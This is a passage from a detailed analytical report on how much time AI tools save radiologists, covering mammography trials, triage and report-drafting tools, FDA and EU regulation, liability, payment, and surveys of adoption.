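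The times are still useful for working out how many hours the normal mammograms take. In the AI group, these were 59 percent of the mammograms but took only about 46 percent of the reading time, so radiologists would save about that much time if they stopped reading them.

### Why these savings do not carry over to the United States

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. A US clinic that adopted the Swedish trial's method would need more readings than it does now. Women in the trial's AI group had about 1.15 readings each, 44 percent fewer than the 2.07 in the comparison group but 15 percent more than the single US reading.

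For the same reason, replacing the second reader with software saves American radiologists no time. If a clinic used AI as an extra reader, somebody would have to check its flags. In Aberdeen, 12.4 percent of all the women had a mammogram that the software flagged and routine double reading had cleared. Most of those checks were quick, but they would all be new work.

An American clinic could save radiologists' time if nobody read the mammograms that the software classified as low risk. Each unread mammogram would save one reading in the United States and two in Europe, so an American clinic would save about half as many hours per woman. The saving per reading might be larger, since many American clinics use tomosynthesis, a type of mammography that produces a stack of thin image slices and takes longer to read.

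Faster readings would also save time, but the Swedish and British studies provide no evidence on reading speed because they measured how many readings people did, not how long each one took.

### Mammograms and X-rays that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged normal. Radiologists had found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, and these would have gone undetected. The detection rate would still have been about 17 percent higher than without AI, mainly because the software's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses in that group.

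The true number of missed cancers could be higher. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had tagged normal, or about 1 in 4,300, compared with 1 in 7,700 in the AI group. The difference may be partly chance, but radiologists may also look less carefully at a mammogram with a "normal" tag. At the comparison group's rate, the AI group's normal-tagged mammograms would have included about 36 cancers, still only about 2 percent of the cancers found in that group. These figures don't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

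A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tried this approach in a prospective trial of 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Every woman's images went through both standard double reading and a process in which software cleared the low-risk images by itself and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI-supported process reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard double reading.

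It also led to 14.8 percent more recalls, and the researchers could not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to that of double reading. Allegretto's AuntMinnie report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8 percent for double reading and 5.5 percent for the AI approach, but wrongly says that the trial met its standard on recalls.

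Extra recalls take up a lot of radiologists' time. In the Norwegian figures, a reading takes 41 seconds and assessing a woman who has been called back takes about an hour. The table below uses these figures to compare the Swedish trial, the Spanish trial and the German simulation.

| Per 1,000 women | Sweden (MASAI) | Spain | Germany (PRAIM simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings avoided | 920 | 1,270 | 1,130 |
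| Reading hours saved | 10.5 | 14.5 | 13 |
| Change in number of recalls | +1.5 | +7 | −5.7 |
| Net hours saved | 9 | 7.5 | 18.5 |

The Spanish process avoided the most readings but saved the fewest hours, because the extra recalls took up about half the time saved on reading. These estimates are rough because reading times differ between countries, the table leaves out meetings to settle disagreements, and the Swedish difference in recalls could be due to chance. The Spanish process also found one more cancer per 1,000 women, so some of the extra recalls were worthwhile. Its recalls rose only among women who had standard mammography, not among those who had tomosynthesis.

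The German simulation saves the most time because it also avoids recalls. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If nobody had read those mammograms, 1,885 healthy women would have avoided further tests, but 20 cancers would have been missed or diagnosed later. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a medical judgement, but it greatly affects the number of hours saved.

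The share of scans that the software removes also depends on where people set its threshold. The German developers set it to tag about 60 percent of mammograms as normal, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a simulation in which researchers set it to exclude about half. A company can raise this share by loosening the threshold, so the percentage means little without the number of missed cancers.

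The other main candidates are normal X-rays, especially of the chest. Software that clears some of these without a radiologist already has European approval. Langlotz cites studies in which AI could identify up to 40 percent of outpatient X-rays as almost certainly normal, with the whole process at least as accurate as when people read every X-ray. In his model, he assumes that software will take 40 percent of all X-rays off radiologists' lists within five years, with a range of 30 to 50 percent.

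That is generous for two reasons. The evidence is for outpatients, and hospital inpatients are much less likely to have a normal X-ray. If half of a hospital's X-rays were of outpatients, and the software cleared 40 percent of those and no others, it would remove 20 percent of the total. Normal X-rays are also probably quicker to read than abnormal ones. If the difference were as large as it was for the German mammograms, removing 40 percent of X-rays would save about 28 percent of the reading time.

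Missed findings are harder to count for chest X-rays than for mammograms. Screening programmes can check cancer registries to see which women later developed breast cancer. If software wrongly clears a chest X-ray with early pneumonia, the patient may come back for another a few days later without anyone connecting the two. Researchers usually have to ask specialists to reread the X-rays that the software cleared, so their estimate of missed findings depends on how carefully the specialists look.

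### Triage changes the order of the work

A triage tool can save a patient's life by getting an urgent scan read sooner, even if it doesn't reduce the radiologist's total reading time. Suppose ten CT scans are waiting, each takes ten minutes to read, and the last one shows a blood clot in the lungs. Without triage, the radiologist opens that scan after 90 minutes. If software moves it to the front, the radiologist opens it immediately, but reading all ten scans still takes 100 minutes.

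Beger and colleagues note that triage tools have substantially shortened the time to diagnosis, but that nobody has documented whether radiologists then spend more of their time on complex cases. A shorter time to diagnosis helps the patient, and perhaps the emergency department, but it can't be used as a value of *s* in the formula for hours saved, although vendors sometimes describe it as a gain in efficiency.

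Langlotz assumes that triage cuts reading time by 1 percent, with a range of 0 to 5 percent, because some evidence suggests that radiologists work slightly faster when software sorts cases by complexity. The German radiologists who read the normal-tagged mammograms in one batch may have saved time in a similar way, but we can't tell how much without a comparison. A triage tool can also slow radiologists down if its false alarms repeatedly interrupt them partway through a scan.

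### Detection tools can add work

A detection tool saves time only if it speeds up the search by more than the time the radiologist spends on false marks.

Radiologists now have far fewer false marks to review than they did with older tools, at least on mammograms. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier British study in which older software made 1.59 false marks per examination, while the Google software they tested made 0.12 per examination in women without cancer.

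Two of the breast studies timed the extra work. In the German study, the median reading time was 99 seconds for mammograms that the software flagged as highly suspicious and 30 seconds for those it left unclassified. Suspicious mammograms are harder to read, which explains some of the difference. Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment on 1,077 of them, so more than half of the alerts took up time without changing the assessment.

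In Aberdeen, staff reviewed 1,345 examinations that the software had flagged and double reading had cleared. About 63 percent of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, and about 90 percent took a minute or less. If each review took the midpoint of its time range, the total was roughly 12 hours for each reviewer. The reviews led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. That is about an hour of each reviewer's time per cancer, much less than the 26 hours estimated above for an extra cancer found by a second human reading. However, adding these reviews to normal double reading increased the workload by 6 percent.

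The most common reason for dismissing a flag in Aberdeen, accounting for 54 percent of dismissals, was that the same feature appeared unchanged on the woman's earlier mammograms. Software that compared new images with old ones might avoid many of these false alarms.

The evidence for other scans is weaker. Langlotz found weak evidence that detection tools speed up the reading of chest X-rays and none for any other type of study. He assumes a 5 percent saving on X-rays, with a range of 0 to 15 percent. For everything else he assumes no saving, with a range from 5 percent less time to 5 percent more. He also expects some tools to add about 2 percent to reading time. These tools look for things radiologists don't normally report, such as calcium in the heart's arteries on a chest CT taken for another reason, and the radiologist has to check and report the extra findings.

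These estimates fit how the tools work, since most look for only one thing and the radiologist still has to read the rest of the scan. A fracture detector can save little time on an X-ray that takes a minute or two to read.

### Report drafting

Report drafting could save more time than triage or detection, because every scan needs a report. The best-known measurement comes from Northwestern, a hospital group in Chicago, where radiologists using AI drafts were about 15 percent more efficient at reporting plain X-rays. Langlotz starts from a 15 percent gain for X-rays and assumes 20 percent across all types of imaging, with a range of 10 to 30, because he expects larger gains for CT and MRI.

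The gain might be larger on CT and MRI, because their reports are longer and the radiologist has more to dictate. But the radiologist also has to check the draft against hundreds of images, and checking a statement such as "no enlarged lymph nodes" means looking everywhere one might be. In the example of a ten-minute CT reading with two minutes of dictation, a draft that needed no corrections would save 20 percent of the time. To save more, the radiologist would have to spend less time looking at the images.

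A good draft report might save time by directing a radiologist's attention to the right places. The main danger is that radiologists can also save time by trusting the draft without checking it carefully. Studies of drafting tools therefore need to measure errors as well as time. They should include drafts with mistakes, because radiologists may look less carefully when drafts are right 95 times in 100.

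Time savings also depend on how much of the report the tool drafts. A tool that writes only the conclusion can save at most the time it takes to compose a few sentences. One that drafts the whole report could save most of the dictation time, but it leaves more to verify. Savings from one type of tool shouldn't be used to estimate savings from the other.

The time saved also depends on who drafts the reports now. Langlotz compares drafting tools to trainees for practices that have none. In a teaching hospital, where residents already write many first drafts, the software would mostly save the residents' time. The senior radiologist would still have to check each draft, and might take longer if the software's mistakes are less familiar than a resident's.

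Even the 20 percent figure is ambiguous. Langlotz describes it as a productivity gain in one place and as a cut in interpretation time in another. A radiologist who becomes 20 percent more productive reads 12 scans in the time 10 used to take, so each scan takes 17 percent less time. A 20 percent cut in time per scan would raise output by 25 percent. The difference is small here but grows with larger claims. A 100 percent productivity gain, for example, only halves the time per scan.

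Drafting is one of the few areas where Langlotz's model relies on a published measurement. For tools that summarise a patient's history, he found no published data on productivity and assumes a 2 percent saving in reading time. For automatic selection of scan protocols, he cites a result that software could handle 69 percent of studies with 95 percent accuracy, and assumes that radiologists would spend 60 percent less time on the task. But the cited research measured accuracy rather than time, and the saving could be much smaller if somebody has to review all the choices to catch the wrong 5 percent.

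### How to judge a claim of time saved

When a hospital, company or newspaper says that AI saves radiologists time, these questions help judge how much of the claim to believe.

1. *What did they time?* Imperial College London's press release on the simulation at five British services says that AI cut the time taken to read a scan by almost a third. The figures behind it are Imperial College London's counts of 195,983 and 288,616 "reads". The second number is more than two reads for each of the 115,973 mammograms, so it probably counts each arbitration as several reads. It is an estimate of total workload, and the time a person takes to read one scan need not have changed at all.

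2. *What was the baseline?* A saving against two readers doesn't apply where there is one, and a saving against dictating from scratch doesn't apply where a resident writes the first draft. In a before-and-after comparison, the mix of scans may also have changed. If a department sends its hardest cases elsewhere in the month it installs the software, reading times will fall anyway.

3. *Did they count checking and correcting?* The clock should run from when the radiologist opens the study until the report is signed, including dismissing false marks and fixing the draft. Later work counts as well, such as arbitration, recalls, phone calls about wrong reports, and extra scans to follow up findings that turn out to be harmless.

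4. *Which scans did the software skip?* In Aberdeen it could not read about a tenth of the examinations. A coding error also kept it from receiving the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of those otherwise eligible, because the connection timed out whenever the mammography staff were inactive for half an hour. A saving measured only on the scans that the software processed will overstate the saving for the whole department.

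5. *Was the work as good?* Radiologists can read faster at any time by being less careful. A claim of time saved needs a measure of missed findings from the same study, ideally one that includes cases where the software was wrong.

6. *Who produced the number, and how?* Vendors often publish figures for minutes saved per shift without describing the comparison, and these are best treated as claims to be tested. Company involvement doesn't make a study worthless. Google employees were among Warren's co-authors and employees of the software company Vara among Eisemann's, but both teams published their counts, which is why it is possible to recalculate the results. Radiologists' own impressions are useful for deciding whether a tool is pleasant to use. They are weak evidence about minutes, because work that feels easier can seem faster than it is.

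## Check whether the rules allow AI to read alone

In the United States, a physician must interpret a mammogram before a clinic can issue the report, however accurate the clinic's software is. Since September 2026, a company has been able to sell software in the European Union that reports some mammograms without a radiologist, but national guidelines determine whether screening programmes may use it. Where a physician must read every scan, AI can speed up the reading but can't eliminate that work.

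Four things have to be true before software can take a read off a radiologist's list:

- A regulator has approved the software for use without a reader.
- No other law requires a physician to interpret that kind of scan.
- The hospital can afford the change, either because the payer still pays for the scan or because the hospital saves more than it loses.
- Someone accepts liability when the software misses something.

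If any one of them is false, a radiologist will probably still read the scan.

### What the FDA's categories allow

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most radiology AI is in Class II, the middle one, where a company must meet requirements that the FDA wrote for that type of device. The company usually also files a 510(k), an application to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, a page of the online federal regulations, defines the main types.

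| Type of software | What it does | What the definition rules out or leaves to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Notifies clinicians of urgent scans | May not mark the image or remove cases from the reading queue |
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Does not replace a qualified radiologist's review or recommend a diagnosis |
| Diagnosis of suspected cancer | Describes how suspicious a lesion looks | The clinician makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment |
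| Combined detection and diagnosis | Finds, locates and describes fractures, lesions and other disease | Does not replace a complete review by a clinician |

Software that cleared normal chest X-rays without a radiologist wouldn't fit any of these types, so its maker could not claim that it is equivalent to an existing triage tool. The maker would have to ask the FDA to create a new type through the De Novo process, or go through the much more demanding approval process for Class III devices.

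The testing requirements are also designed for software that works with a clinician. For three of the four types, the company has to show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it. For triage tools, it has to show effective triage, such as a shorter wait before someone looks at an urgent scan. Software that works alone has no clinician to help, so the FDA would have to decide what to measure instead and how many missed findings to tolerate.

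The FDA has once allowed AI to read images of the eye alone. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in primary care with no clinician interpreting the result, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. But IDx-DR looks for one disease, while software that calls a chest X-ray normal has to rule out every finding that matters, which is much harder to test.

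The FDA doesn't appear to have authorised any software to issue the final result on a radiology image by itself. Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that current AI systems are approved only to support clinical decisions. Recent authorisations fit that description. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices across all of medicine between April and June 2026, 84 of them authorised through the 510(k) process. The other two led to new device types, one for neurological classification and one for assessing burns.

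Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that two radiologists' organisations, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and RSNA, asked the FDA to wait before opening a route for autonomous tools. They objected partly because nobody had research-based criteria for ensuring that such software would work equally well at different hospitals. Their request also covered software that only identifies normal scans. Langlotz assumes that software will take 40 percent of X-rays off American radiologists' lists within five years. For that to happen, the FDA would have to create a new device category and hospitals would have to adopt the software in that time.

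### The FDA's refusal to relax its checks

Harrison.ai, which makes the Harrison.Rad model, petitioned the FDA to exempt the four types of software in the table from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey describes the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, and two of them are also relevant to autonomous reading.

The petition argued that a company with a clearance for one product had shown that it could develop others properly. The FDA replied that experience with one use may not carry over to the next. Over several years, it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a similar product on the market.

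The petition also argued that radiologists would easily notice if a change made the software worse, because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed. When software flags a spot on a screening mammogram, often only a biopsy can show whether the flag is right, so the radiologist may not notice the decline in time. If the FDA doubts that radiologists would catch these errors even when they read every scan, it will presumably want strong evidence before it lets a company remove the radiologists.

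Software that doesn't analyse images faces looser rules. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says that guidance the FDA updated in January 2026 may help tools that summarise findings a radiologist has already made, such as those that write only the conclusion of a report. Any software that analyses the image itself is still a medical device under FDA regulation.

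### Breakthrough status is not clearance

In 2026 the FDA gave "Breakthrough Device" status to at least three tools that draft radiology reports from images. Cognita's tool received it in March, Aidoc's in June and Harrison.ai's in November. Companies announce this status in press releases, and readers can easily mistake it for approval.

Breakthrough designation helps a company apply for FDA authorisation. The company gets more regular contact with the agency, more flexible trial designs where appropriate, and priority review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). Nearly 1,300 products have had the status, and the FDA doesn't usually explain why a particular device qualified. Companies still can't sell tools that turn images into draft reports until the FDA authorises them. Some radiology practices already use such tools, but in research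 studies approved by an ethics board.

Aidoc's breakthrough device designation is also narrower than the headlines suggest. Its tool, First Read, analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), but according to Palmer, the designation covers only detecting and describing four life-threatening findings.

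Harrison.ai's tool is for investigational use only. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), also reports that only 16 percent of Breakthrough devices have been authorised for sale, although two of Harrison.ai's four have. The total presumably includes devices still in testing, so the eventual share is probably higher.

It is unclear how the FDA should test these tools. A draft report could mention any of thousands of findings, and Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing each one would be "infeasible". The report also has to state each finding's location, severity and any change since the last scan correctly. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models, finds them generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

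If the FDA authorised all three tools, radiologists would read scans faster but would still have to read all of them. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49 percent in a pilot study, far more than the 15 percent gain at Northwestern. Hospitals should wait for a larger study, preferably one that the company didn't run, before relying on that figure.

### What Europe has approved

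European Union law also sorts medical devices by risk, into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The class of diagnostic software depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A "notified body", an organisation that a national government authorises to inspect products, then checks the software. If the software passes, the company can put the CE mark on it and sell it across the EU. The classes don't specify whether a radiologist must also read the scan, so a company can get a certificate for autonomous use without waiting for a new category.

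Approval for a device may not include permission to use it unsupervised. Oxipit's ChestLink, which received a CE mark in 2022, sends out reports on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and passes the rest to a radiologist, according to The Verge Today. Oxipit pointed out that most X-rays in primary care show no problem, so the software could take over many reads. The same article says that behold.ai, a British company, reported receiving clearance in 2020 for software that diagnoses normal chest X-rays, but British regulators required a radiologist to evaluate all of its decisions.

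Certification for breast screening followed in two steps. In October 2025 Vara, the Berlin company whose software the German PRAIM study tested, received a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader, so one radiologist still reads each mammogram. On 2 September 2026 it announced a Class IIb certificate for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara (2026) calls this the first such certificate for breast AI in the world.

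The certificate covers only organised screening of the general population, so a woman who comes in with a lump still needs a radiologist. The software may report only the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist has to read each of the others. Vara also runs a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks changes in each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and other daily signals. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram at that site.

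The words "at least one" could greatly affect radiologists' hours. In PRAIM, the mammograms that the software tagged normal took about 46 percent of the reading time. If no radiologist read those and one, instead of two, read the rest, reading time would fall by about 73 percent. That combination needs its own trial, because the Spanish trial and the German simulation both kept two radiologists on the mammograms that the software did not clear.

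Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for the certificate. But, as The Next Web points out, the study tested AI-supported double reading, and only the simulation covered the certified use.

ATMON can quickly detect a new scanner that changes the software's scores, but a cancer on an unread mammogram may come to light only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and the software clears 12,000 of them. At the rates in PRAIM, about two or three of those 12,000 would have a cancer that radiologists would have found. If that number doubled, the site could need years to tell the change from chance.

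No screening programme appears to be using the autonomous mode yet. Vara says in a post about the certificate that programmes won't adopt the mode immediately and that some national guidelines do not permit it. Software from Lunit, a Korean company, is closer to routine use. According to Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, Lunit announced in September 2026 that the software would act as an autonomous second reader at sites in Stockholm.

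### Laws that require a physician to interpret the scan

American mammography has the clearest rule. eCFR's *Quality standards* requires clinics to prepare a written report on every mammogram, including the name of the physician who interpreted it. The regulations separately define an interpreting physician as a licensed physician who meets set qualifications (eCFR). A report from software alone would therefore break the rule even if the FDA had approved the software. The FDA could rewrite the regulation, but the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, the law behind it, also requires a physician to interpret mammograms, so Congress would probably have to change that law too.

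If the law did change, the qualification rules would cause a further problem. To stay qualified, a physician has to read at least 960 mammograms every 24 months. If a radiologist at a small clinic reads 2,000 in that time and software took over 60 percent of them, only 800 would be left, and the radiologist would lose the right to read the difficult ones. The clinic would have to give the remaining work to fewer people or send it elsewhere. Physicians may count examinations that a colleague has also read, which would help, but the extra reading would use up some of the time saved.

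No federal standard this detailed covers chest X-rays or CT scans. State rules on who may practise medicine matter more for those exams, so the rules could change in one state before the others.

The EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. Some countries might accept a radiologist taking responsibility for a site's software as a whole, while others might require a radiologist to look at each image. In breast screening, national guidelines usually determine which applies.

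The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices such as Vara's. The Next Web reports that the EU has deferred this requirement for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Overseeing a system is different from reading every scan. Vara presents ATMON as the oversight that the Act will require, which is plausible if a person at each site can interpret its warnings and stop the software. An automatic switch that nobody watches would be harder to defend as human oversight.

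### Who pays when nobody reads the scan

Medicare generally pays for a scan in two parts. One covers the equipment and staff, and the other pays a physician to interpret the images and write a report. If no physician interprets the scan, the second payment doesn't apply.

Suppose a hospital is paid $10 for a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, and the radiologist's time costs it $8. If it let free software read the X-ray instead, it would save $8 but lose the $10 payment. It would gain only if the radiologist had other paid work to fill the time, or if insurers started paying for the software's reading. Medicare already pays for autonomous retinal exams under their own billing code, so the obstacle isn't permanent.

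A hospital system on a fixed budget doesn't face the same loss. Jack Brunner, radiology director of the Los Angeles County health department, explains in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that the department's revenue is largely fixed, so any financial gain from AI would have to come from lower costs. A European screening programme with a set budget similarly keeps whatever it saves on reading. Payment rules are therefore likely to hold back autonomous reading more in American fee-for-service hospitals than in Europe.

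They also affect radiologists' own pay. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Hall that many breast radiologists are now paid according to the RVUs they produce, and that most of those units come from screening. If software read many of the screening mammograms, these radiologists would keep the slow, complex cases and could earn much less. This financial interest doesn't make their safety concerns wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence behind them.

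### Who is liable for a missed cancer

When a radiologist misses a tumour in a report they signed, the patient knows whom to sue. Seth, a neuroradiologist, argues that without the radiologist, the hospital, the treating physician and the software company could each blame the others. Software companies disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis, so a hospital that used their software unsupervised would be taking a risk that nobody has clearly defined. Seth is an executive at Rad AI, which sells tools to radiologists, and so has an interest in keeping them in the process, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

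A contract could solve the liability problem. A company confident in its software could insure it and agree to cover claims, and the premium would show how large insurers thought the risk was. In an invented example, if a screening clinic's software missed two cancers a year and the average claim cost $500,000, the clinic or company would need to set aside up to $1 million a year, which might exceed the cost of the radiologists' time. Most missed cancers don't lead to a successful claim, but the calculation has to include an estimate of what claims would cost.

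A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Patients harmed by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They will still have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult because even good software misses some cancers.

### The dispute over replacing radiologists in New York

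All four conditions came up in an argument that began on 25 March 2026, when Mitchell Katz spoke on a panel of hospital executives. Katz is an internist who heads NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, he proposed that AI read the scans first and radiologists check only those it flagged as abnormal. He expected "major savings" and better access to breast screening, and asked the other executives whether they should push New York State to change its rules.

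Two of them agreed. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center network, said that when its AI gives a negative result for a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

Lubarsky's figure of 3 per 10,000 needs a definition before anyone can rely on it. In the Swedish trial, standard double reading was followed by 17.6 interval cancers per 10,000 women, so 3 would be a large improvement. In PRAIM, radiologists found between 1.3 and 2.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms that the software had tagged normal. Lubarsky's figure is much closer to these, which suggests that it may leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

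Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Doctors Council (2026), the union representing physicians in Katz's hospitals, said technology should strengthen professional judgement, not replace it. Brunner, who had worked under Katz's deputy in Los Angeles, called the remarks unrealistic and unhelpful. He said the technology wasn't ready and expected lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to resist the legal changes.

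Brunner also argued that the savings would be small. Radiologists' labour is less than 1 percent of his department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would save at most $92 million a year, while he expects the deficit to reach $1.2 billion within four years. This is a good argument against relying on AI to fix a hospital system's finances, but it doesn't answer Katz's point about access. A hospital that can't find enough radiologists might want the software even if it saved no money.

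Katz is right only if software working alone misses no more cancers than a single American radiologist, the finances and liability are workable, and the law changes. New York can't change the law alone for mammograms, because the federal rule applies in every state. Suhail's position requires unsupervised reading to be dangerous even on the easiest scans. The German simulation is evidence against that for screening mammograms, although it assumed that two radiologists would read each of the remaining scans, which American clinics don't normally do.

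Katz's "great deal of radiologists" is the weakest part of the claim. Even at Norway's breast centres, radiologists spend less than a tenth of their time reading screening mammograms. American radiologists spend most of their reading time on other scans, especially CT, and neither Vara's certificate nor ChestLink's covers those.

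## Measure how widely the tools are used

The time savings above apply only to scans on which somebody uses the tool. To estimate the hours saved nationwide, we also need the share of scans that involve AI, and the United States seems to have no national count of that. People usually cite figures that are easier to find: how many devices the FDA has cleared, how many departments have bought one, or how many radiologists say they use AI.

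These figures can differ greatly even for a single hospital. In an invented department, 20 radiologists read 1,000 studies a day. Its one AI tool looks for bleeding on head CTs. Twelve of the radiologists read head CTs, and the department does 50 a day.

| Measure | Result for this department | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Devices cleared | One entry on the FDA's list | Whether one hospital bought the tool or a thousand did |
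| Departments with a tool | Counts as a user | How many tools it has, and how often anyone uses them |
| Radiologists who say they use AI | 12 of 20, or 60 percent | How many of their studies involve AI |
| Studies that AI touches | 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent | Whether the tool saved any time |

Only the last measure belongs in an estimate of hours, and it has the least data behind it.

### What the FDA's list counts

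The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Radiology accounted for 75 percent of the decisions dated in the first half of 2026. The figure of about 1,400 devices quoted early in the year covers devices up to the end of 2025. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 by then, including 1,094 for radiology. The FDA authorised 235 AI devices in 2024 and 335 in 2025.

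Each entry in the list on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page is an authorisation, so a company that updates its software and gets a new clearance appears twice. FDA staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in published summaries, and the agency cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

Many of the radiology entries have little to do with reading scans. Lee and Youn could identify the type of imaging for only 629 of the 1,094. The other 465 were general software for processing or managing images. The 629 include 34 devices for planning radiation therapy and 41 for dental imaging, which is work done mostly by other professions. Five scanner makers (GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Canon and United Imaging) hold about 340 of the radiology authorisations. Some of their software probably runs inside the scanner, where a radiologist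 may never notice it.

Health Imaging reports that in 2020 American practices were using only 40 of the more than 80 algorithms that the FDA had cleared, and that no commercial product had a utilisation rate above 9 percent. Qure.ai has only 26 FDA authorisations, less than 2 percent of the list, but more than 2,100 American hospitals have its software, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

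### Departments that have a tool

In Britain, 75 percent of radiology departments used AI to identify features on scans in 2025, up from 69 percent in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' workforce census, which AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* summarises. In the United States, the research company KLAS interviewed 206 organisations between May 2023 and April 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare organizations ramp up AI use in imaging tasks* reports that more than half were using AI for at least one imaging task, compared with 17 percent in 2018. Organisations that handled more scans were more likely to use AI, so the result depends partly on which ones KLAS interviewed.

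The Netherlands has the most detailed count, although it is now old. *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2023) reports on a questionnaire sent each spring from 2020 to 2022 to a contact person in each hospital organisation the researchers could reach. The number of organisations using AI rose from 14 to 19 to 23, while the number that replied fell from 43 to 33. The researchers noticed that hospitals without AI tended to drop out.

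That makes the 2022 share hard to estimate. The 23 users were 70 percent of the organisations that replied and 33 percent of all 69 in the country. If every organisation that didn't reply had been using AI, the share would have been 86 percent. The true figure is probably much closer to 33 percent, given which organisations dropped out.

The Dutch survey also shows that an organisation can count as an AI user with only a few products. The 23 organisations had 68 installations between them, or about three each, mostly for chest CT, head CT and bone X-rays. Together they used 34 of the 202 products available with a European CE mark. A department with three such tools could easily use no AI on most of its scans.

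### Radiologists who say they use AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR) ran its first survey on AI from 13 April to 20 May 2020 and received 1,861 responses. About a third of respondents used AI in their practice, according to Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* The exact figures, 493 people and 33.5 percent, imply that only about 1,470 people answered that question. Those 493 people are 26 percent of everyone who responded to the survey.

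Later US figures differ widely. Issue Number One reports that around 30 percent of US radiologists used AI in their routine clinical work in 2025, but does not name the survey. This figure is so close to the 2020 result that it may be derived from it. In 2026 the American College of Radiology reported that nearly 90 percent of the members it surveyed used "some form of AI" in practice.

AI use could not plausibly have tripled in a year, so much of the gap must come from how the question was worded and who answered it. "Some form of AI" could include a chatbot that summarises research papers. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that 81 percent of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI in their practices, most commonly to summarise research and write clinical documentation. Most of those physicians don't read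 scans for a living, so the finding that 90 percent of radiologists use AI isn't much evidence about how many use it to read images.

The main European survey has similar problems. For *Impact of AI on radiology* (2024), Zanardo, Visser and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to about 28,000 members of the European Society of Radiology between January and March 2024, and 572 of them, or 2 percent, completed it. Of these, 48 percent were using AI in clinical practice, 25 percent planned to, and 27 percent neither used it nor planned to.

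Because so few members replied, even a modest difference between AI users and non-users in their willingness to answer could distort the result. If 30 percent of members used AI and users were twice as likely to answer, about 46 percent of the replies would come from users. More than half of the respondents worked in university or teaching hospitals, and only 61 percent were fully qualified radiologists. The rest included residents, radiographers and physicists.

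The wording also mattered within this survey. Only 26 percent of respondents had never used any AI tool, so the share of "users" is 74 percent if we count people who have tried one and 48 percent if we don't. Of the 151 people who described how they used large language models in their work, 98 used them for research or scientific writing and 18 for image annotation and reporting.

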